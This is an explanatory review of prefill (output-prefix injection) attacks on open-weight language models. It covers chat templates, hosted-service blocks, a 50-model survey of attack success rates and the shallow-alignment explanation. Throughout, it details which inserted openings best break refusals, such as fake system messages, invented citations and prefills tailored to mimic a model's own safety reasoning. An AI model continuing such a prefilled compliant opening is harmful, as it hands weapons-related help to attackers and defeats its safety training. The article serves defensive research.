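# Defences against output-prefix injection in open-weight language models

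## What output-prefix injection is and what a developer loses by releasing weights

Output-prefix injection is a way to get a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, usually words that sound like agreement, and the model continues from there. Researchers also call this a prefill attack, because text placed at the start of a reply before the model generates anything is called a prefill. The attack requires very little skill and no change to the model, but the attacker must control how the reply begins. Who has that control depends on who is running the model.

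Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own computers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes requests from a customer's program and returns replies. They can reject requests that include the start of the model's answer, and they can check the model's output. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, loses both controls on release.

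### Tokens, templates and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

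Chat works the same way. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the main download site for open-weight models, stresses that every such model, chat-trained or not, only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template turns that sequence into a conversation by adding special tokens that mark which text belongs to the system (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the user and the model. When someone types a question, the software puts a marker for the user's turn before it and a marker that opens the model's turn after it, then passes the whole string to the model. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message. The format is a convention that each model learns in training, and even Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which descend from the same base model, use different markers.

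A language model has no mechanism to verify who wrote each part of its input. Whoever assembles the input string decides which text appears in the user's turn and which in the model's.

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, until words of refusal become the most likely text to follow the marker that opens the model's turn. This changes what the model tends to write, but Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) point out in *Sockpuppetting* that models often pick up harmful information from their original training text, and that fine-tuning them to refuse does not remove it.

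### Writing the model's first words

Let x stand for the request, already wrapped in its template, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the reply. Normally the software draws the first reply token from the distribution

P(y₁ | x)

and each later token from the same model, given x and everything written so far. Under a prefill, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, p₁ to pₖ, and generation starts one place further on, with

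P(yₖ₊₁ | x, p₁, …, pₖ).

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) give this definition in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, their large survey of the attack. The number k is the prefill depth. The model's parameters and the request are the same in both expressions, and only the text after the vertical bar has grown. The attacker has already filled position 1, where the model would probably have begun a refusal. The model can still refuse at position k+1, but a refusal is less likely after an apparent agreement (a later section explains why).

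A harmless case shows the same mechanism. Hugging Face's example has a user ask for an answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read. Left alone, a chat model might open with a friendly sentence, and a program expecting pure JSON would then fail on it. So the developer writes the start of the reply:

`{"name": "`

The prefill ends with an open quotation mark, so the most likely next token is the beginning of a name, followed by the rest of a well-formed record. The model skips the pleasantries without being told to because the prefill has already started the record.

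Models that write out their reasoning before answering can take a prefill in either the reasoning or the answer. If the prefill is in the answer, Hugging Face's software closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model continues directly from the answer text. If the prefill is in the reasoning field, the software leaves the block open, and the model continues the supplied reasoning.

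The attack first appeared in the research literature in December 2023, when *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two families of early open-weight chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Earlier that year, Zou and colleagues had assumed that an attacker could write only in the user's turn, so their method ran a long computer search for odd strings that, when added to the request, would make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Vega and colleagues observed that anyone with the weights can skip the search and type the agreement at the start of the reply. They put the older method's computing time at one to two hours per request, and expected that a person could write a prefill in under a minute.

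The software supports prefilling because it has many legitimate uses. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written when all the company's models accepted prefills, recommended the technique for skipping preambles, enforcing JSON or XML, and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Huawei Cloud suggests it for completing code and for drafting articles and emails from a given opening. Safety researchers also depend on it, since evaluations of alignment and of resistance to attack often prefill a model's output, according to Wang, Mahajan and colleagues in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. A defence that broke every prefill would also block these uses.

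### Four attackers

How much a defence is worth depends on what the attacker controls. Four cases cover the ground.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What remains as an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted service without prefilling | The user's turn, and often the system instructions and earlier turns | Refusal training, the block on prefills, the operator's filters, loss of the account |
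| User of a hosted service that allows prefilling | All of that, plus the opening of the reply | Refusal training, the operator's filters, loss of the account |
| Local runner | The whole token sequence, the template, the running software and the number of attempts | Whatever the developer built into the weights |
| Weight editor | All of that, plus the weights themselves | Any training that survives the editing, and gaps in what the model ever learned |

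The local runner uses the released weights unchanged. The weight editor alters them, either by abliteration (removing the internal direction most associated with refusal) or by harmful fine-tuning (training the model on harmful examples so that it stops refusing). Most research on prefilling does not cover the weight editor. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, for example, assume an attacker who either holds the weights or uses an API that accepts prefills, and who cannot change the model.

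### What a hosted service can do

The most direct measure is to reject the prefill. The service checks the order of the messages and, if the last one is an unfinished model turn, rejects the request before running the model.

Anthropic has stopped supporting prefilling model by model. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, does not support prefilling. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that a prefill sent to Fable 5.1 returns an error, as it did on Fable 5. In October, Anthropic warned developers that prefills in code written for its small model Haiku 4.5 can fail on the successor, Haiku 5.5.

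OpenAI blocked prefilling before Anthropic did. In a developer-forum thread about models from mid-2024, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a staff member wrote that the company had no plans to allow prefilling, although customers would like it, because "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Ted Sanders of OpenAI has since described the same policy, under which developers may insert a complete invented reply into the conversation history but may not give the model a partial reply to finish. Sanders also urged Anthropic to block prefilling, and welcomed the block when it arrived on Opus 4.6.

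There is no industry-wide rule, though. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also publishes open weights, documents a test feature in its *Chat Completions API* that lets callers supply the text the answer must begin with, as well as reasoning text. Huawei Cloud documented a similar option in August 2026. Customers of these two services fall in the table's second row.

A service that accepts prefills can still filter harmful answers. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that sort text into permitted and forbidden, alongside its main models. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists one for biology and one for cybersecurity. When a classifier declines a request, the service marks the response as a refusal and names the policy area. Judging by the billing rules in Anthropic's release notes, some refusals arrive before any output and others partway through, so the service can cut off an answer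 that has already begun. A filter on the output can therefore catch a harmful answer however it started. A reply to Sanders, evidently from someone at Anthropic, gave as one reason for allowing prefills a belief that the company's Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of such filters, were robust to them.

A host also knows something about its customers. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, keeps data from that model for 30 days, and can restrict or ban an individual end customer. Anthropic can also withdraw a model altogether, and every request to the old Claude Haiku 3 on its API has returned an error since April 20, 2026.

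### Why none of this survives release

The block on prefills is a rule in the software between the customer and the model. Anyone who runs the model locally supplies that software, so they can prefill without hacking anything. *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the manual for vLLM, a widely used program that serves open-weight models, documents prefilling as an ordinary setting that is off by default. Another setting lets the caller supply a different chat template.

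A developer that releases weights also loses control over filters. It can publish a classifier, a separate program with its own weights, alongside the model and recommend it, but anyone running the model locally can leave the classifier off. Struppek and colleagues give this as the reason open-weight models have to rely mainly on safeguards trained into them. The developer also receives no requests from local users, so it cannot log requests or ban users, and it cannot retire copies on other people's machines.

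Whether an open-weight model is exposed depends on who operates it. A hospital or bank that runs one for its own staff can restore every measure above, which puts its users in the position of an ordinary customer. Vega and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a service that keeps users out of the model's turn protects against the attack whether or not the weights are public. In *Sockpuppeting* (Do, 2026), a test by the security company Trend Micro, Amazon's hosting service rejected every prefill aimed at Llama 3.1 8B, a model that anyone can download and prefill at home. Do adds that common self-hosting programs, including vLLM, do not enforce such a check by default, so an operator who wants one has to add it.

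Checks during generation help only if the operator wants them, so a developer can defend against someone running the model locally only by working on the weights before publishing them. The developer can train the model to keep refusing after a prefill or keep dangerous knowledge out of it.

### How studies keep score

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a stated judge scores as harmful. The rate can depend heavily on the judge. Vega and colleagues ran one attack on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and had the answers scored by Llama Guard, a classifier built to detect harmful content, and by one of the researchers. Llama Guard judged 66% of the answers harmful, and the researcher judged 91% harmful. They disagreed on about 37% of the answers, mostly because the classifier did not flag text that the researcher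 called harmful. The team suspected that the classifier gave too much weight to apologetic phrases and too little to what came after them. The researcher also counted an answer as harmful if the model gave the content and then took it back, because the attacker has the content by then.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill in five versions each, or 115 attempts per request, and one of their two headline rates counts the attack as successful if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on about 90% of requests. They therefore also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, to separate the effect of the prefill from that of repeated attempts. An any-attempt rate suits someone running the model locally, who can retry many times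 unobserved, but it is not comparable with a per-attempt rate.

An attack counted as successful does not always give the attacker something useful. Vega's team noticed that some of the answers counted as successes were vague or wrong. Struppek's team set a stricter standard, requiring one judge to rate the answer at least four out of five for practical help with the harmful aim and a second judge to call it harmful too.

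A defence can reduce any of these rates to zero by refusing everything, so studies also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They usually report it as the share of a harmless test set that the model refuses. Choosing that set is hard because a harmless request can have the same wording as a harmful one. In an example from OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, someone asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. That person might be preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building a bomb. A test set of obviously harmless requests, such as cake recipes, would not show that a model had become useless for questions like this.

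## How often current open-weight models give way to an inserted opening

An attacker who can try several inserted openings (prefills) gets a harmful answer to almost any request from almost any open-weight model. The main evidence is Struppek and colleagues' February 2026 survey of 50 models from six developers. All 50 gave harmful answers under some prefill, and most did so on more than 95% of the requests. A single prefill chosen in advance succeeds much less often, and a few recent reasoning models resist prefills fairly well when these are not tailored to them.

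### The survey of 50 models

The team's main test set was ClearHarm, which contains 179 requests with no innocent reading and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A publicly downloadable, uncensored version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote the prefills for 20 of the 23 strategies, and short scripts produced the rest. Some strategies open with an agreement to help, some cite an invented authority or source, some begin the instructions, and some garble the text. None imitates the way a particular model usually responds.

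Two judge models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, scored the answers. They read the request and what the model wrote after the prefill, but not the prefill itself, so the attacker's own words of agreement could not count against the model. Unless one judge is named, the survey figures below count an answer against the model only if both judges did.

The survey reports two success rates, which can lie far apart. Let S(r, a) equal 1 if at least one of the five versions of strategy a gets a harmful answer to request r, and 0 if none does. With n requests in the set,

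best-strategy rate = maxₐ [ (1/n) Σᵣ S(r, a) ]

any-strategy rate = (1/n) Σᵣ [ maxₐ S(r, a) ]

The best-strategy rate describes an attacker who uses one strategy for every request, while the any-strategy rate describes one who tries all 23 on each request until one works. If strategy A works only on the first of two requests and strategy B works only on the second, the best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 100%. Even the best-strategy rate allows five tries per request, and the researchers pick the best strategy after seeing the results, so an attacker new to a model would probably do somewhat worse with a first guess.

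The table gives the share of ClearHarm requests that drew a harmful answer from some of the larger models in the survey by Struppek and colleagues.

| Model | No prefill, 115 tries | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 67% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 88% | 97% |
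| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 30% | 91% | 100% |

The results without a prefill are needed to judge how much a prefill adds. For 91% of the requests, Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, withstood 115 attempts without a prefill, but it answered every request with at least one of the prefills. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests when the team kept asking without a prefill, so a prefill could add little. The headline count of 50 also includes 13 base models, which have not been through chat training and rarely refuse. They answered between 70% and 98% of the requests without a prefill. The evidence that prefills overcome refusal training comes from models such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7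 and Qwen3-Next Instruct, which mostly refuse when asked plainly and mostly comply after a prefill. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which uses the survey's strategies and requests to test a defence, accounts for this by subtracting the rate at which a model complies without a prefill.

Qwen3-Next Thinking seems much more resistant than the other models partly because of the scoring rule, which counts an answer only if both judges flag it. The judges often flagged different answers, so the model's best-strategy rate was 32% under this rule, compared with 88% using GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 97% using Qwen3Guard alone. On StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 requests on topics from disinformation to illegal goods, its any-strategy rate was 80%, slightly higher than on ClearHarm.

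Larger models did not resist prefilling any better. Meta's Llama 3 chat models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and their any-strategy rates all fall between 97% and 98%. Size does help against plain requests. Over 115 tries without a prefill, the rate falls from 93% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 67% for the 405-billion one. In one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the larger models were easier to attack, with an any-strategy rate of 70% at 4 billion parameters and 84% at 235 billion. Struppek's team raises the possibility that the cause is a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token, but GPT-OSS also has that design and its two sizes are about equally vulnerable.

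These rates measure how often models fail to refuse, not how much their answers would help someone trying to make a weapon. Most of the requests are general factual questions rather than hard technical problems, and the team did not check whether the answers were correct. It expects most of them to be correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions.

### Which openings work

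The best-known prefill, a short all-purpose agreement to help, was one of the weakest. It worked on 19.6% of requests, averaged over six of the models in the table, with GPT-OSS-120B tested on an empty reasoning stage. An agreement that named the topic of the request worked on 47.1%. The highest averages went to prefills that imitate a message from the system (73.7%), cite invented scholarship (67.5%) or start a set of instructions (67.3%). Garbled text did badly. Some strategies suited particular models. For example, switching to another language was effective on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

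*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found a much larger effect from one generic agreement. It cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, and from 100% to 15% on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. Kwon detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is a looser test than asking two judges whether the answer gives practical help. The looser test can't fully explain the larger effect, because a content check on the small Qwen model found coherent harmful text in 94% of the answers that were not refusals. Kwon's models are also older and mostly much smaller, and the requests came from AdvBench, an earlier test set. Newer training may have taught models to resist the familiar opening but not others, though the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

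Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested how far an unskilled attacker could get with trivial changes to that familiar opening. They used three prefills: an agreement that names the request, and two variants that differ from it mainly in formatting. They ran each prefill once on each of the first 100 AdvBench requests and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of the three prefills worked. The attack succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. Without a prefill, each model refused more than 93% of the requests.

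Of the three, Qwen3-8B was the most reliable at refusing plain requests and also the easiest to attack with a prefill. Formatting alone accounted for much of its vulnerability to prefills. The ordinary agreement worked on 61% of requests and one reformatted variant on 98%, although that variant brought no comparable gain on the other two models. A developer who tested Qwen3-8B with the ordinary agreement alone would have underestimated the attack's success rate by nearly 40 percentage points. The results from the first 100 requests also held up on all 520 in AdvBench, where the combined rate was 88% for Llama and 27% for Gemma. The absolute rates depend on a single judge model, which the researchers checked by hand only informally. They had dropped an earlier judge because it tended to score an answer as a refusal when the model warned about the harm and then helped anyway.

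The same study tested an attack that needs much more computation, in which a computer search finds text to place in the model's turn. Running the strongest version on all three models took about 119 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. It outdid the simple prefills only on Gemma, with 31% against 22%, though its result came from a different set of 100 requests. On Llama and Qwen, three sentences that required no search did better, so Dotsinski and Eustratiadis advise defenders to worry about simple prefills first.

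Gemma-7B's relative resistance seems to come from its tendency to continue the inserted text briefly and then refuse, sometimes making the reply incoherent. The other two models also did this, Qwen least often. The researchers have no firm explanation for the difference, but this behaviour clearly limits what a prefill can achieve, and others have deliberately trained models to do it.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis conclude that defences for open-weight models must be internal. The attack operates on the model's own output, and they expect conventional input and output filters to offer limited protection. They also ask anyone who proposes a defence to test it against a range of prefills. As far as they knew, nobody had tested the published defences against even a small set of prefills used together.

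### Prefills in the reasoning stage

A model that reasons before it answers can reconsider even after a prefill, but in the survey by Struppek and colleagues, models often did so too late. When a prefill opened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, a successful attack typically produced the harmful content in the reasoning itself, often as orderly steps or working code. The model then often refused in its final answer. Struppek and colleagues rightly counted these cases as successes because anyone running the model locally can read its reasoning.

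OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, usually responded to a prefill in its reasoning by briefly explaining why the request was not allowed and then refusing, which kept the any-strategy rate to 25%. When the team left the reasoning stage empty and put the prefill at the start of the answer, the rate rose to 100%, and harmful answers averaged 1,754 tokens. Even without a prefill, leaving the reasoning stage empty raised the share of requests the model complied with at least once in 115 tries from 1% to 30%. Much of GPT-OSS's resistance evidently depends on reasoning about the request first, a step that anyone running the model locally can skip.

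Skipping the reasoning stage makes GPT-OSS-120B worse at hard problems. The model normally solves 96.2% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With an empty reasoning stage, almost every prefill strategy cut its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points, and the three strategies with the highest attack success cut it by 17 to 38 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average loss was about 15 points. The prefills left the two Qwen3-Next models' normal way of working in place, and those models lost little or no accuracy on the mathematics problems under most strategies. So the loss comes mainly from the missing reasoning. The lower accuracy is a weak deterrent to attackers, because many harmful requests depend more on recalled facts than on careful deduction.

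An attacker who studies the model can avoid most of the loss. Struppek's team wrote a prefill for GPT-OSS that mimics the model's own safety analysis and concludes that it should answer. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and produced longer answers, 2,912 tokens on average, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only 4.8 points. A prefill tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy, and 83.8% when the team also cut the reasoning short. These results took little tuning. The low figures in the table for both models therefore apply to an attacker who has not looked at how they usually reason. At its strongest, prefilling obtained harmful answers about as often as abliterated copies of the same models gave them.

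Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, separate the effect of inserted reasoning from that of an inserted reply. They put 100 AdvBench requests to three models under six conditions. They tested no reply prefill, a fixed one and one matched to the request, each with and without a page of malicious reasoning written by an uncensored model. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model released in April 2026, has open weights. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 are closed, but the team could prefill them because at least one of each company's interfaces still allowed it.

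| Inserted text | DeepSeek V4 Flash (open weights) | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Fixed opening | 19% | 78% | 1% |
| Matched opening | 56% | 83% | 1% |
| Reasoning and fixed opening | 65% | 99% | 1% |
| Reasoning and matched opening | 76% | 97% | 0% |

Malicious reasoning did not work by itself, but adding it to a fixed opening more than tripled the opening's success on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Brůna and colleagues attribute this to where the inserted text stops. Their reasoning ends with a complete sentence, after which many continuations are plausible, including a refusal. The opening of the reply stops mid-sentence, and the natural way to finish the sentence is to comply. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not measure the probabilities that would confirm it.

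This experiment differs from the survey's, in which prefills in the reasoning worked well on several models, so the two results may not conflict. Struppek's team supplied only the first words of the reasoning, let the model write the rest, and counted harmful content in the reasoning as a success. Brůna's team supplied the whole train of thought, with a closing line meant to stop the model from adding to it, and assessed what the model wrote next.

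Under the fixed opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash began to give harmful content and then broke off in another 22% of its replies. The same model judged the whole experiment, including its own replies, which is not ideal, though its scores matched a human rater's on 92 of the 100 replies the team rechecked.

Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever gave way, and Brůna and colleagues take this as proof that developers can fix the problem. That inference is weaker for open-weight models, because a test through Anthropic's API can't show how much of the resistance comes from the weights and how much from other safeguards, and only the protection in the weights would remain after a release. The problem has also persisted in open models newer than those the survey tested. In November 2026, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, were still developing a defence against prefills for models as recent as Qwen3.5-4B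 and Gemma 4 E4B.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

A defence might bring the success rate of a single try down to a few percent, but a local runner can simply keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each try has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the survey's 115 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹¹⁵, or about 97%. If each try has a 0.1% chance, the figure is about 11% for 115 tries and 63% for a thousand. To keep the overall chance below 1% over 115 tries, a defence would have to limit the chance of success on each try to roughly one in 11,000.

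Real tries are not independent in this way, so the formula can be far off. In the survey, Kimi-K2-Thinking without a prefill gave harmful answers to 7.8% of the requests in its worst batch of five tries. If every request had carried the same risk, 23 such batches should have drawn harmful answers to about 85% of them, but the actual figure was 8.9%. A few requests succeeded repeatedly, and the model refused the rest practically every time.

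The formula fails here because it applies the average success rate to every request. Two models could both have an average success rate of 3% per try. In one, every request has a 3% chance, and 115 tries break 97% of them. In the other, 3% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the share broken stays at 3% however many times the attacker tries. Most models are between these two cases.

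Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the cases in between by letting each request have its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set the curve's shape, and the average probability is α/(α + β). For large N, the share of requests still unbroken is then approximately

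C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small α means that many requests have a probability close to zero, and the unbroken share then shrinks slowly. With α = 0.3 and β = 9.7, for example, the average is again 3% per try, but 115 tries break about 54% of the requests.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on attacks that rewrite the user's request. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. One attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on a single try but stronger by the fifteenth. Single-try rates can therefore mislead a developer about which attack or defence deserves attention. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation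 Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that much of the increase in success comes between a small and a moderate number of samples, as one would expect if attacks succeed first on the easiest requests.

Attempts at the same request can also be near-copies of one another. When software runs a model so that it always chooses the most likely token, the same input gives almost the same output each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hundred supposed attempts differed only because of small irregularities in the serving software, and recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced. Changing the prefill is a much better way to get a new attempt. Kimi-K2-Thinking's rate barely changed when the survey team repeated the plain question, but switching strategy worked on some requests where repetition had failed.

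Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, would record a false success on about 68% of requests after 115 tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a model judged the answers. The survey's two-judge rule guards against such errors. In its plain-question baseline, Qwen3-Next Thinking had a recorded success on only 0.6% of requests after all 115 tries, so the judges rarely mistook its ordinary refusals for harm.

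A defence's average failure rate on a single try doesn't show whether the failures are spread across all requests or concentrated in a few. A defence that lowers the attacker's chance of success on every request from 50% to 3% does little to stop someone who can keep retrying. One that blocks 97% of requests completely and fails every time on the other 3% has the same average but is far more effective. Distinguishing the two takes many tries on each request, with different kinds of prefill and, ideally, some written for the defended model.

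## Why a few inserted words can switch off refusal

Ordinary safety training mostly changes how a model begins its reply to a harmful request. It has much less effect on what the model writes after a harmful beginning, so an attacker who supplies that beginning, called a prefill, bypasses most of the training's effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named this problem shallow safety alignment. Later work on the models' internals suggests that prefills succeed through the same tendency to continue a text that makes language models coherent.

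### How far into the reply safety training reaches

Chat models refuse in very similar words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test how much these phrases matter, Qi and colleagues used the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training, and prefilled their replies with a refusal, whereas an output-prefix injection attack prefills the start of a compliant reply.

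The base models looked almost safe when their answers began with a refusal. Without an inserted opening, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The most effective of five refusal openings reduced that to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even each model's least effective opening reduced the rate to about 16% for Llama and 14% for Gemma. In ordinary text, people who apologize for not helping rarely go on to help, and base models learn this pattern before any safety training. A developer could therefore get a model through most safety tests just by making it likely to start its answers with a refusal.

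To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, along a harmful answer. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards wrote the answers. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. At position k of the answer it is

D(k) = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × log [ P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

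where x is the request, the y's are the tokens of the harmful answer so far, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. It grows when the chat model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Chat training also changes tone and formatting, so the high values at the start don't reflect safety training alone. The low values later are more informative, because they mean that well into a harmful answer the chat model predicts much the same next words as a model that hasn't been trained to refuse. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence falls from about 1.8 near the start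 to about 0.5 later.

If the protection sits in the first few tokens, a prefill that covers them should remove most of it. Qi's team prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the opening tokens of those same harmful answers and had GPT-4 judge the results. The attack success rate rose from zero with no prefill to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase. Some of the protection does go deeper, because the rate levelled off below the base model's 68.6% and the chat model still refused, or at least avoided harm, on a good share of requests even after 40 tokens.

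The diagnosis also applies to attacks that insert nothing into the model's turn, such as Zou and colleagues' automated search for adversarial prompts. Another attack only varies the sampling settings until the model happens to start its answer without a refusal. This attack drew harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

### A small example with two probabilities

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Write h₁ for the first token of a harmful answer and h₂, h₃ and so on for the rest. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

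P(h₁, h₂, … | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Suppose safety training has pushed the first factor down to 0.001 and left the second at 0.9. (A real answer can be worded in many ways, so the 0.9 is best read as the chance of some harmful continuation.) The whole answer then has probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or about one in 1,100, so anyone who tests the model by asking it plainly will conclude that it is safe.

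An attacker who supplies h₁ removes the first factor from the calculation, and the probability rises to 0.9. To make the model as safe with the prefill as without it, training would have to lower the second factor to 0.0009 for every opening an attacker might choose.

### Why training rarely visits harmful openings

Developers usually teach refusal in two ways, and according to Qi and colleagues, both barely change the second factor. In supervised training, the model imitates replies that people have written. Nobody asked to write a good reply to a request for bomb-making instructions would give the first step and then decline, so the model sees no examples of a reply that switches from complying to refusing.

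In reinforcement training, the model writes its own replies and receives a reward or penalty for each. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening. With the numbers above, about one in a thousand sampled replies would have such an opening. The model is therefore almost never penalised for what follows a harmful opening, and its average reward is already close to the best possible.

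A third cause is that safety training mainly changes the opening words of a refusal, even though the whole refusal, which may run to hundreds of tokens, is used for training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Training adjusts the model in proportion to its error. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the push on that token's score is 1 − p. At the start of a refusal, a base model might give the right word a probability of 0.01, so the push is 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, the base model can already finish it, so p might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05.

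The team proves a version of this. The proof assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives each next token of the training reply a probability above 1 − ε. The effect of any small weight change on the predictions there is then at most C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights can move the model's raw scores. For a fixed number of small enough training steps, the predictions beyond that position stay close to the base model's. The result covers supervised training and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

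Real models meet the assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but exact-token probabilities were around 0.5, far from certainty. Lyu's team treats these measurements as support for a weaker form of the assumption. The theorem is best read as explaining the direction of the effect, not its size.

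Bach and colleagues also blame weak training signals at later positions, but for a different reason. An early token influences every prediction after it, so the weights that handle it receive corrections from many predictions, whereas a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. They then tested whether the remaining similarity to the base model does any harm. They lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the chat model did while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating. The success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. The intervention raised the divergence to between 6 and 10, far above anything ordinary training had produced. The experiment shows that moving a model away from its base model's behaviour can stop the attack, but it does not isolate which parts of that behaviour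 matter.

Inserted text can also switch off refusal after the reply has begun. Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. This succeeded more than 75% of the time on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, and an insertion of ten tokens could be enough. The models tended to continue whatever the most recent text had started. A defence that covers only the opening of the reply would fail this test, and one that covers the first hundred tokens might fail too.

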